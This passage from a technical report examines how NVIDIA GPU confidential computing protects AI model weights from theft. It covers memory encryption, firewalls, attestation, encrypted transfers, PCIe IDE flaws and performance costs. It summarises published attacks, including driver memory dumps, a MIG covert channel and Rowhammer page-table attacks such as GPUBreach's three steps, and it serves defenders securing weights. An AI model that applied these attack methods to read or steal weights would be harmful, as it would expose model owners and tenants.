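To encrypt HBM, NVIDIA would have to put a cipher in the path between the GPU and its memory. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second amounts to 500 billion blocks per second. A circuit that decrypts one block per cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 2 billion blocks per second, so the GPU would need 250 of them. Authentication tags would also take up memory and bandwidth. Jain and colleagues call encrypting HBM prohibitive, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

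NVIDIA also has less reason to encrypt HBM than server makers have to encrypt DRAM, because an attacker can fit an interposer under an ordinary memory module but can't reach HBM's wiring inside the GPU package.

Even with encrypted HBM, the weights would still be in plaintext in the GPU's caches and registers.

### What confidential mode does instead

In confidential mode, a security processor on the GPU called SEC2 sets up the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that holds the customer's data. The mode takes effect only after the GPU resets. Several barriers then surround the region:

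- A firewall on the PCIe connection stops the host from reading the region or most of the GPU's control registers.
- A similar firewall stops other devices from reaching the region over NVLink.
- Once a compute unit has used protected memory, it can't access any memory outside the region. An attempt to do so causes a fault, so a program can't simply write the weights to a place that the host can read.
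- The GPU's copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.
- NVIDIA disables JTAG, a standard debugging port that engineers use to inspect the inside of a chip.

The GPU also has to erase, or scrub, memory before someone else uses it. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. When a program frees memory, the driver writes commands to overwrite it and signs them with a key it shares with SEC2. SEC2 checks the signature before carrying them out, so the host can't change which memory the GPU erases. When SEC2 resets the GPU, it deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

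Gu and colleagues found two gaps in how the driver scrubs GPU memory. The driver doesn't encrypt the scrubbing commands, so the host can see when and where the GPU erases memory. The signal that reports the end of a scrub is also unprotected in shared memory, where the host could tamper with it. In principle, a false signal could cause the driver to reuse memory before the scrub finishes, but they don't report recovering any data this way.

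### Some registers remain readable

Gu and colleagues also tested the PCIe firewall by acting as a hostile administrator. The host accesses the H100's registers, small storage locations that control the device or report its state, through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. Their test program read the whole window four bytes at a time, making 4,194,304 reads in each mode.

| What the read returned | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
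|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall works, but it doesn't show that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, and Gu and colleagues have asked it to explain why the remaining ones have to stay visible. They found one minor leak, which is that the host can see a pointer that moves whenever the GPU records a memory fault.

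The scan covered registers, so the 1,042 values are not pieces of a model. It tested only whether the host could read registers, and one that the host can write to could be more dangerous. The scan also covered only one GPU model and one firmware version, so a cautious operator could repeat it after each firmware update and investigate any newly visible fields.

### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

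Published descriptions of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, differ on whether it encrypts HBM. In at least one, it does, but Gu and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Yin and Wang all describe HBM as protected by access control alone.

Two of these three papers cite the third, Gu and colleagues' study of a Hopper GPU, on this point, so the three are not independent evidence. Gu and colleagues also didn't inspect the contents of HBM. They reason that a GPU can only process data that is in plaintext in its memory, but this doesn't quite follow, because a memory controller can decrypt data as it reads it, as already happens in server CPUs.

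Yin and Wang add speed measurements from a B300, a Blackwell GPU. With confidential mode on, multiplying two large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications over 6.4 gigabytes of weights took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. They consider these results consistent with HBM that has a firewall but no encryption.

However, the single multiplication barely uses HBM. Each matrix had 8,192 rows and columns of two-byte numbers, so the two inputs and the result fill about 403 megabytes. HBM can move that much in 0.05 milliseconds, but the multiplication takes

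2 × 8,192³ operations ÷ 1,574 trillion operations per second ≈ 0.70 milliseconds.

Even if encryption halved the speed of HBM, the multiplication might take no longer. The chain of multiplications is a better test because its weights don't fit in the GPU's cache, but it too would take longer only if memory speed limited it.

In a third test, which measured memory speed more directly, throughput did fall in confidential mode, from 3,156 to 2,879 gigabytes per second, or 0.912 of normal. Encryption could cause such a drop, but so could many other things, especially since even the faster result is well below what the B300's memory can deliver. Yin and Wang ran each of their main benchmarks only once and use them to support large effects, not small differences.

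A GPU that runs at almost full speed may or may not be encrypting its memory, because memory encryption built into the hardware can have little effect on speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured Llama 2 on Intel CPUs in virtual machines with and without TDX, which encrypts memory, and found that TDX slowed the model by only 3–7%.

Only documentation from NVIDIA or a physical inspection of the memory could settle whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Until then, operators should assume that it holds plaintext. If they are wrong, they will have guarded the GPUs more carefully than necessary, which is much less harmful than guarding them too little.

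### The RTX PRO 6000 and Rubin

The RTX PRO 6000 is also a Blackwell GPU, but it uses GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, so the wiring between them is easier to reach. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the card encrypts traffic to its external memory. NVIDIA may encrypt only the memory connections that run across a circuit board and rely on the package to protect the others.

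The slowdown from confidential mode is a poor indicator of whether a GPU encrypts its memory traffic. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode slowed the same serving software by about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the B300. The RTX PRO 6000 slowed less even though it encrypts memory traffic, because most of the slowdown came from the connection between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU.

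Encrypting the data on the wires between a GPU and its memory stops a technician with a probe from reading it, but doesn't stop hostile software that reads memory through the GPU, because the GPU decrypts the data for it. Buyers should also ask whether the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, because TEE.fail exploited that weakness in server DRAM.

Jain and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, describe the Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, as NVIDIA's largest protected domain, covering the NVLink connections of a whole rack. That would protect data moving between the rack's GPUs, but the description doesn't cover how each GPU stores the data. An operator buying Rubin should ask NVIDIA whether the HBM is encrypted.

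### Four ways to attack GPU memory

| Attack | Who can attempt it | What they could get | Does confidential mode help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory through the driver | Someone with root access to the host | Everything in GPU memory | Yes, it blocks the host |
| Reading leftover data | A later user of the same GPU or program | Fragments of an earlier user's data | Yes between customers, but not between users of one program |
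| Flipping bits in memory | Someone who can run a program on the GPU | Other programs' memory and possibly control of the host | Partly, by keeping other customers off the GPU |
| Opening the package | A chip laboratory | Plaintext from HBM | No |

### Copying memory through the driver

On a GPU without confidential mode, the driver can read all of the memory. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) adds a function to NVIDIA's driver that makes the GPU's copy engines send any range of GPU memory to the host, which saves it in a file. An attacker needs root access to install the modified driver. Jain and colleagues copied 48 gigabytes in about 45 seconds. At that rate, copying the example model's 17.5 gigabytes per GPU would take about 16 seconds.

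Zhang and colleagues built the copying tool in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* to study how GPUs organise memory, and it runs in the driver of the machine that contains the GPU. The tool is strong evidence that root access to an unprotected host exposes the weights, but not that a neighbouring machine can reach them. Jain and colleagues nonetheless attribute to the paper an attack in which a host that has no part in running the model reads the GPU's memory over idle PCIe capacity, without executing any code on the victim's host.

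Zhang and colleagues present an attack on Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into separate partitions. They found that the partitions share a cache of recently used memory addresses. A malicious program in the victim's partition can fill this cache in a pattern, and a program in another partition can detect the pattern by timing its own memory accesses. The programs sent up to 31 kilobits per second this way on a commercial cloud. At that speed, stealing the example model's 140 gigabytes would take 418 days, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. The attacker must first get a program into the victim's partition.

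### Data left behind by earlier users

GPU memory, like host memory, can still hold an earlier user's data after a program frees it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a language model's answers from data left in GPU memory, but they don't defend against such attacks.

Confidential mode reduces the danger by scrubbing memory when a program frees it, but serving software often keeps memory instead of freeing it. PyTorch, the library that many AI programs use, holds on to large areas of GPU memory and reuses them to avoid requesting more from the driver. Jain and colleagues note that the same physical memory may pass from one user's request to another's. The driver doesn't scrub it between requests because PyTorch hasn't freed it.

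A correctly written program won't show one user another's data, because it overwrites memory before reading it. A bug could still expose the old data. Operators can give each especially sensitive customer a separate process and end it when the work is finished, which returns the memory to the driver.

### Flipping bits to get around access control

DRAM stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows. A program that reads one row repeatedly can make charge leak from the rows next to it until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped only eight bits across four memory banks, but flips in a model's weights could cut its accuracy by up to 80%.

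Flipped bits can also help an attacker read data. Each program on a GPU has its own page tables, which translate the addresses that the program uses into physical locations in memory. They keep programs apart, because a program can't reach a location that its tables don't list. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as everything else. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked them in three steps:

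1. The attacker's program finds a row with a bit that it can flip, then manoeuvres the driver into placing one of the program's own page tables there.
2. It flips a bit in the table, so that one of its addresses now leads to a different location.
3. It gets the driver to put another of its page tables at that location. The program can now edit this table like ordinary data, and can use it to reach any part of GPU memory.

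The attack needed no special privileges. On an A6000, the researchers used it to read another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights. They then took control of the host, even though its standard hardware protection against rogue devices was on.

The attack was run with the GPU's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, turned off. This was a realistic setting, because two cloud providers offered similar GPUs with error correction off by default. NVIDIA recommends turning it on as a defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this isn't always enough.

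*GPUThor* attacks memory far more intensively than *GPUHammer*. With error correction off, it caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. With error correction on, it sometimes flipped two or three bits in the same 16 bytes, which is more than error correction can repair. The GPU detects a double flip and shuts the program down, but only after about 10 milliseconds. That is long enough for the program to use its altered page table to take over the host, if the host's protection against rogue devices is off. A triple flip can escape detection, and Lin and colleagues used one to take over a host that had this protection on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the attack itself took less than two minutes.

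All of these attacks were on GDDR6 memory. *GPUThor* caused no flips on any of the GPUs with HBM that Lin and colleagues tested. This is reassuring for operators of large clusters, but it doesn't prove that HBM is immune. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes laboratory tests of a related effect in four HBM2 chips. Disturbing the memory for one to four seconds produced about 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as leaving it idle. The researchers had turned off refresh, which regularly restores the charge in every row, so such flips would be much harder to cause in normal use.

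An operator should leave error correction on and avoid sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. A sudden rise in corrected errors may indicate an attack, although Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand.

### Opening the package

NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks on an opened GPU package. These attacks are difficult because each stack of HBM has 1,024 tiny data connections buried inside the package, and an attacker would have to tap them while the GPU is running.

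An attacker who tapped a GPU's HBM would have no encryption to work around, unlike the researchers who tapped server DRAM. Someone who recorded one of a B300's eight HBM stacks would get readable pieces of perhaps an eighth of that GPU's weights. An AI company trying to stop the most capable states therefore has to rely more on tracking its GPUs and guarding the building than it would if GPU memory were encrypted.

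### Shuffling the weights makes theft harder

A company that can't use confidential mode can still make a copy of GPU memory harder to interpret. CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, breaks up the orderly layout that makes weights easy to recognise by loading the layers in a random order and scattering the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also sends meaningless traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone copying the memory.

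The CloakLM paper reports tests on L40S GPUs. It calls their memory HBM, but the L40S uses GDDR6. The attacker had a copy of the GPU's memory, knew the model's design and had a correct example of its output. The attack arranged pieces of memory in different orders until the rebuilt model gave the right output. It rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time when CloakLM was used.

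The number of possible orders explains the difference. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can go in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders, far too many to try. The protection was also cheap. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the model then ran at its normal speed. The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of an eight-billion-weight model, and increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

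But the weights on each page are still in plaintext. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, most of its weights will have changed only slightly, so an attacker can put the stolen pages in order by comparing each one with the published weights.

A complete copy of GPU memory includes the page tables, which list the physical page that holds each part of a program's data. Zhang and colleagues extracted the page tables of every running program from their own memory copies. An attacker with these tables may be able to undo the scattering, and would then only have to work out the order of the layers. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the tables, but the copying method they tested against captures all of GPU memory.

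CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", meaning that rebuilding a stolen model should cost more than training a new one. An eight-hour test of one method doesn't establish that it would. CloakLM may stop a thief who has only a fragment of memory or little expertise, but an operator should still treat a copy of shuffled GPU memory as a stolen model.

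## Connecting a confidential virtual machine to one GPU

A confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode each keep the host out of their memory, but the host still controls the path between them. Before weights can cross that path safely, the virtual machine has to agree on encryption keys with the GPU and check that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product running approved firmware.

### From reset to the first calculation

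Nertney and Mandakolathur outline the start-up sequence, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed many of its details on an H100:

1. An administrator turns on confidential mode. The GPU can store this setting in a small memory chip that works without power.
2. The administrator resets the GPU so that the mode takes effect.
3. The GPU starts its internal processors in a fixed order, and each runs only firmware with a valid signature. The driver in the virtual machine supplies some of this firmware through shared memory. The host could alter it there, but the GPU would then reject it.
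4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions.
5. A verifier program in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report.
6. The verifier marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

The ready mark doesn't prove that a GPU has passed attestation. According to NVIDIA (2025), users can set it by hand, and it is already on when a GPU starts in developer mode. That mode keeps the encryption but turns on performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. A GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so a company should release its weights only after checking the attestation report.

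### How the virtual machine and GPU agree on keys

SPDM uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a connection that others can read. Suppose both sides publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The driver secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The GPU secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder for 5³, which is 10. The driver then calculates the remainder for 10⁷, and the GPU calculates the remainder for 17³. Both get 14, which is their shared secret.

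The host sees 5, 23, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret numbers to compute 14. Finding one is easy with numbers this small but infeasible at the sizes real systems use. A hostile host could still pose as the GPU and run its own exchange with the driver. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign its side of the exchange.

On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 working keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and six protect traffic with SEC2, the security processor. The other 32 are split among the eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for system drivers.

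### What the attestation report contains

The verifier first checks the GPU's identity. It collects a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key. The chain links the key that signs the report to the key that NVIDIA burned into the chip, and then to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service that every certificate in the chain is still valid.

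The report contains 64 measurements, each a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's approved values for those versions and rejects the GPU if any measurement differs.

This report covers only the GPU, so the owner of the weights also needs the CPU's report on the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks both before the owner releases the decryption key.

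### A weight tensor's route into GPU memory

The example model's 140 gigabytes of weights fit on a single B300. One of its tensors (arrays of numbers) might be a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, which takes up 134 megabytes. It reaches the GPU as follows:

1. The virtual machine decrypts the weight file in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software on the CPU encrypts a piece of the tensor with AES-GCM, using a copy engine's key and the next IV. It also computes an authentication tag.
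3. The software puts the ciphertext and tag in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the virtual machine shares with the GPU.
4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes it to the compute protected region.

Asad and Grunseid found that when copying data back from a B200, NVIDIA's software handled about 517 kilobytes at a time. At that size, the software would transfer the tensor in about 260 pieces.

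### Why a readable bounce buffer doesn't expose the weights

The host can read the entire bounce buffer, but the buffer contains only ciphertext, and the host doesn't have the keys to decrypt it. AES-GCM's tags and message counts also let the GPU reject altered or replayed data. The same protections apply against a PCIe interposer.

Because the IV changes each time, sending the same tensor twice produces different ciphertext. This avoids the weakness in server memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited. The host can still see how much data passes and when, and it can delay or block transfers.

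The protection also depends on the software encrypting everything sensitive before it reaches the buffer.

NVIDIA warns that IVs can run out in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. A 96-bit IV has almost 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, enough to last trillions of years at a million messages per second, so the part that counts messages is probably much shorter. When IVs run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is much safer than repeating an IV.

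In August 2025, Blackwell's single-GPU mode did not support replacing the keys during a session. An operator can restart the virtual machine periodically to limit how much ciphertext an attacker can collect under one key.

### What the host can still see or change

Gu and colleagues examined six paths between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They found leaks or possible tampering on five, but none exposed weights or activations.

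| Path | What the host can see or change | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Plaintext headers and queue positions | Clues about which commands are running, and possibly the power to reorder, repeat or skip them |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | How long each transfer takes | A rough idea of its size |
| Memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault | The number and timing of faults |
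| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | Queue positions and completion signals on the channel that sets it up | Possibly the power to point the GPU at the wrong commands, though it should reject forged ones |
| Memory scrubbing | Plaintext erase commands and unprotected completion signals | When and where the GPU erases memory, and possibly the power to fake a completion signal |
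| CUDA programs, including weight transfers | Unknown | Unknown |

The command path leaks information because each command's contents are encrypted but its header is not. The header includes the number of blocks the command occupies. When a command occupies more than one block, an observer can identify its type from this number with high accuracy.

An attacker can easily find the headers because the driver keeps a table of their addresses in shared memory, and the table's first entry is its own address. The attacker can check the start of every 4-kilobyte page until one contains its own address. The attacker could then edit the queue positions, which might disrupt the GPU's management but wouldn't decrypt anything.

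Gu and colleagues found the timing leak by timing 4,394 transfers. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. They measured from inside the virtual machine, so an attacker on the host might get a less precise signal. Either way, knowing the size of a small driver transfer would do little to help someone steal a model.

The completion signals are probably unprotected because SEC2's hardware can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. The driver also creates an encryption key for scrubbing but doesn't yet use it. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may use this key to hide the commands in future.

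The largest gap in the study is in the CUDA path, which carries the weights, user data and GPU programs. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for this path. Gu and colleagues could see the software request the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, which suggests that it encrypts the data as NVIDIA describes. But they couldn't confirm that it encrypts every sensitive item or protects all of its queues and signals.

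The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and signals and making transfer times less revealing. A customer can't make most of these changes, but can ask NVIDIA which driver version includes them.

### Copying data to the GPU becomes much slower

Companies that sell or run confidential computing did most of the recent performance tests. Yin and Wang work at Phala, Verma and Drean at Tinfoil, and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai. Like Yin and Wang, Verma and Drean generally ran each serving test only once per mode. Asad and Grunseid report repeat runs only for a multi-GPU test, where single runs varied by about two percentage points. These results are therefore good evidence of large slowdowns, but not of differences of a few percent.

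On Phala's B300, the copy speed from host memory to the GPU fell from 55.48 to 11.26 gigabytes per second within one CUDA context, a program's working session on the GPU. At those speeds, the example model's weights would take 12.4 seconds to copy instead of 2.5.

Asad and Grunseid measured a speed of about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200. One CPU core could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, and each GPU used only about one core at a time, however many threads they added. They conclude that the way to increase the speed is to use more GPUs, but they tested only one context. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second on a single B300 by running several processes, each with its own context.

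In confidential mode, copying can be faster with ordinary memory than with pinned memory, which programmers normally use for speed because a GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode on a B300 cut pinned memory's copying speed from 55.7 to between 4 and 11 gigabytes per second, while ordinary memory's fell only from 19.2 to 15.0.

Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 287 seconds with standard software and in 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed. Their loader spreads the weights over eight contexts. It creates these contexts in advance, which takes another 5.2 seconds not included in the 8.4.

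Both loading times are for confidential mode, so the 34-fold improvement doesn't measure how much the mode slows loading. Even at 11.26 gigabytes per second, the model's 63 gigabytes should transfer in under six seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have come from how the standard software read and prepared the weights and issued the copies. An existing loader, fastsafetensors, took 36 seconds.

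The slower path also affects services that move KV caches to host memory. In one test, Yin and Wang restored about 1.1 gigabytes of cache for each request, and the wait for the first new token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing how the software scheduled its work cut the wait to 413 milliseconds.

### Why serving can lose 39% or less than 1%

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the main source of delay is sending commands. Each time the CPU launches a small program, called a kernel, on the GPU, the command crosses the encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on a B200 in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured a larger increase on a B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Both groups found that the delay grows when GPUs run in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode.

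A model may need hundreds of launches for each token. CUDA graphs reduce this cost by recording a sequence of launches that the GPU can replay with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested a simplified model with 181 launches per step:

| How the program sends its work | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One launch at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds |

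Without a graph, confidential mode added about 21 microseconds per launch, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum. Serving software also can't always fit a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a widely used serving program, still sent about 185 commands per step when running a model with nine billion weights, and it lost a third of its throughput.

The other large loss comes from copying each new token from the GPU back to the CPU. In normal mode, the CPU prepares the next step during this transfer, but unpatched software can't do so in confidential mode. This delay caused the 34–39% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured in SGLang with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model. At 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

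Asad and Grunseid got their figure of under 1% with patched software that moves the wait to a separate thread, but they tested a different model, with 72 billion weights. A larger model spends more time calculating, which hides delays, so the patch doesn't account for the whole improvement. The loss also varied with the lengths of the prompt and answer. Across ten combinations, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Another single-GPU test still provides good evidence that the patch works. In that test, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal mode.

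Yin and Wang's results point to the same cause. On a B300 running a 27-billion-weight model, vLLM produced 4,522 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. When they stopped vLLM from overlapping steps, confidential mode rose to 4,104, only about 1% below normal mode with the same setting. The rest of the shortfall from 4,522 came from giving up the overlap.

They also tried moving the wait to a separate thread. In their figures, throughput returned to 92% of its normal level, which closes only about half of the gap, although they describe it as closing up to 92%. This improvement is smaller than Confidential.ai's, perhaps because the two groups used different serving software and models.

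Yin and Wang estimate that each crossing adds a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds, far more than the 12 microseconds for a launch. They inferred this from timings inside the virtual machine, but some of their small copies took only 31 microseconds. The 330-microsecond estimate probably includes time spent waiting for other copies to finish.

NVIDIA also identifies command delays and slower copying as the main sources of overhead. Its headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but its own B300 tests with patched SGLang show throughput losses of 1.0–7.5%. Those tests used a 397-billion-weight model, which is too large for one GPU at the precision tested.

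An operator should therefore use patched software and CUDA graphs, and keep weights and KV caches in GPU memory. The operator should also separately test speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens and checks them together. Verma and Drean found that it raised the single-GPU overhead on Blackwell from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Features that stop working

Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data from other servers has to pass through host memory and the bounce buffer. NVIDIA's August 2025 release also didn't support Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU efficiently, or data sharing with graphics software. Programs can't register existing host memory for direct GPU access either.

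Performance is also harder to measure. The GPU disables its performance counters, and CUDA's standard timer gave wrong results in Asad and Grunseid's tests. They describe this as a deliberate defence against timing attacks, but NVIDIA's notes for a later driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, attribute the wrong times to the order in which signals arrive. That driver includes a workaround, so operators who use this timer should update.

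### Direct access with TDISP and PCIe IDE

Two PCIe standards could remove the bounce buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware, also with AES-GCM.

The CPU no longer has to encrypt the data in software and copy it to shared memory. If the network card also supports TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA could work again.

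| | Bounce buffers | TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|
| What encrypts the data | Software on the CPU, and the GPU's copy engines | PCIe hardware at both ends |
| Can the GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory? | No | Yes, after the virtual machine accepts it |
| CPU support needed | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX Connect or AMD SEV-TIO |
| GPUs | Hopper and Blackwell | Blackwell |

Direct access through TDISP adds a security risk, because the virtual machine must trust the GPU with its private memory. A GPU running flawed firmware might be able to read that memory, which bounce buffers prevent, so checking the attestation report becomes even more important.

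Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that using TDISP with a Blackwell GPU also requires support from the CPU, firmware and drivers, and that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must be able to pass IDE traffic through. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication, with more to follow. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support they needed was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

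Bounce buffers work on a wider range of servers than TDISP does. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers list AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. A buyer who wants TDISP should ask the supplier to demonstrate it on the exact server, with the bounce buffer turned off.

### Flaws in PCIe IDE

In December 2025, the group that maintains the PCIe standard disclosed three flaws in IDE, which four Intel employees had found, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws are in the specification itself, so products from different manufacturers can share them:

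- CVE-2025-9612 lets an attacker reorder encrypted packets without detection, so the receiver may use old data.
- CVE-2025-9613 involves requests that time out. If the device reuses a request's label, an attacker may be able to match an old reply to a new request.
- CVE-2025-9614 involves moving a device from one virtual machine to another. A delayed write from the first may arrive after the second has taken over.

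To exploit these flaws, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe connection. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes the main danger as corrupted or outdated data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the second and third flaws could also compromise confidentiality. None of the flaws lets an attacker simply decrypt recorded PCIe traffic, so they are a poor way to copy a whole model.

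AMD rates each flaw 1.8 out of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database, rates the third 6.5. The scores use different versions of the rating system, so they aren't directly comparable. The third flaw matters most to cloud providers because they regularly move GPUs between customers.

AMD believes the flaws may affect its EPYC 9005 processors, and SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* reports that they also affect some Intel Xeon 6 processors. CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as unaffected, but the connection's security also depends on the CPU at the other end. The operating system may not notice an attack. Firmware updates fix the flaws, and operators moving to TDISP should install them first. Those who use only bounce buffers don't rely on IDE.

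## Extending protection to many GPUs and many servers

One B300 can serve the 70-billion-weight example model, but training it takes 1.12 terabytes of memory, about four times what that GPU has. Training therefore requires several GPUs, and the weights and activations have to travel between them over NVLink and, for larger jobs, over the network to other servers. NVIDIA's confidential modes handle NVLink differently in each GPU generation. On current systems, customers have to encrypt the traffic between servers themselves.

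| | Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | All 8 in the server | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 72 |
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Who controls the NVLink switches | The tenant's virtual machine | The host | To be confirmed with the supplier |

### Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted

In Protected PCIe mode, one confidential virtual machine controls all eight GPUs of an H100 or H200 server and the four NVLink switches that connect them. Data still passes between the CPU and the GPUs through encrypted bounce buffers, but data sent between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext, including the activations in every all-reduce and, during sharded training, the weights.

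According to NVIDIA's introduction to Protected PCIe, the mode treats NVLink as trusted so that GPUs don't have to encrypt the data they send over it. NVIDIA normally treats NVLink and its switches as untrusted, which would require the GPUs to encrypt all of that data. On Hopper, the copy engines do the encrypting, so every exchange would have to go through a copy engine at each end. This would add delay and restrict how programs share data.

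The mode therefore doesn't protect against someone who taps the NVLink wiring inside the server. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, calls this "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" and gives three reasons why a tap would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The tap might also disturb the signals enough for the customer to notice errors or a slowdown.

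An H100 also spreads its traffic over 18 NVLink connections, so a tap on one of them would miss most of it. This makes an attack expensive for now, but that may not last. TEE.fail and DDRop relied on cheap interposers to attack memory, although NVLink signals are much faster than memory signals. The draft SL5 standard requires encryption between AI chips, so Protected PCIe can't meet it.

Protected PCIe mode also requires a tenant who needs two GPUs to take all eight, because GPUs in single-GPU mode can't exchange data directly over NVLink. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, programs in Protected PCIe mode can't share GPU memory with one another through CUDA's standard calls. Serving software often runs a separate process for each GPU, so operators should check that theirs works without these calls.

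### Blackwell encrypts NVLink and can divide a server between tenants

Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink that runs at or near full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the forum. GPU programs can therefore keep reading and writing other GPUs' memory directly.

Software support came later than the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential mode on the B200 for only one GPU per virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the forum thread later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590.

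Blackwell also lets the host divide a server's GPUs into partitions, which NVIDIA defines as groups of GPUs that may exchange data directly over NVLink. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 ready-made partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. A tenant whose model needs three GPUs therefore has to take four. Setting up or removing a partition takes the host 10 to 20 seconds.

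Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once, each with two GPUs. Each tenant could see only its own GPUs, and neither could see the network cards the host uses to manage the switches. Inside one tenant, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the speed they measured from host memory to one GPU within a single CUDA context.

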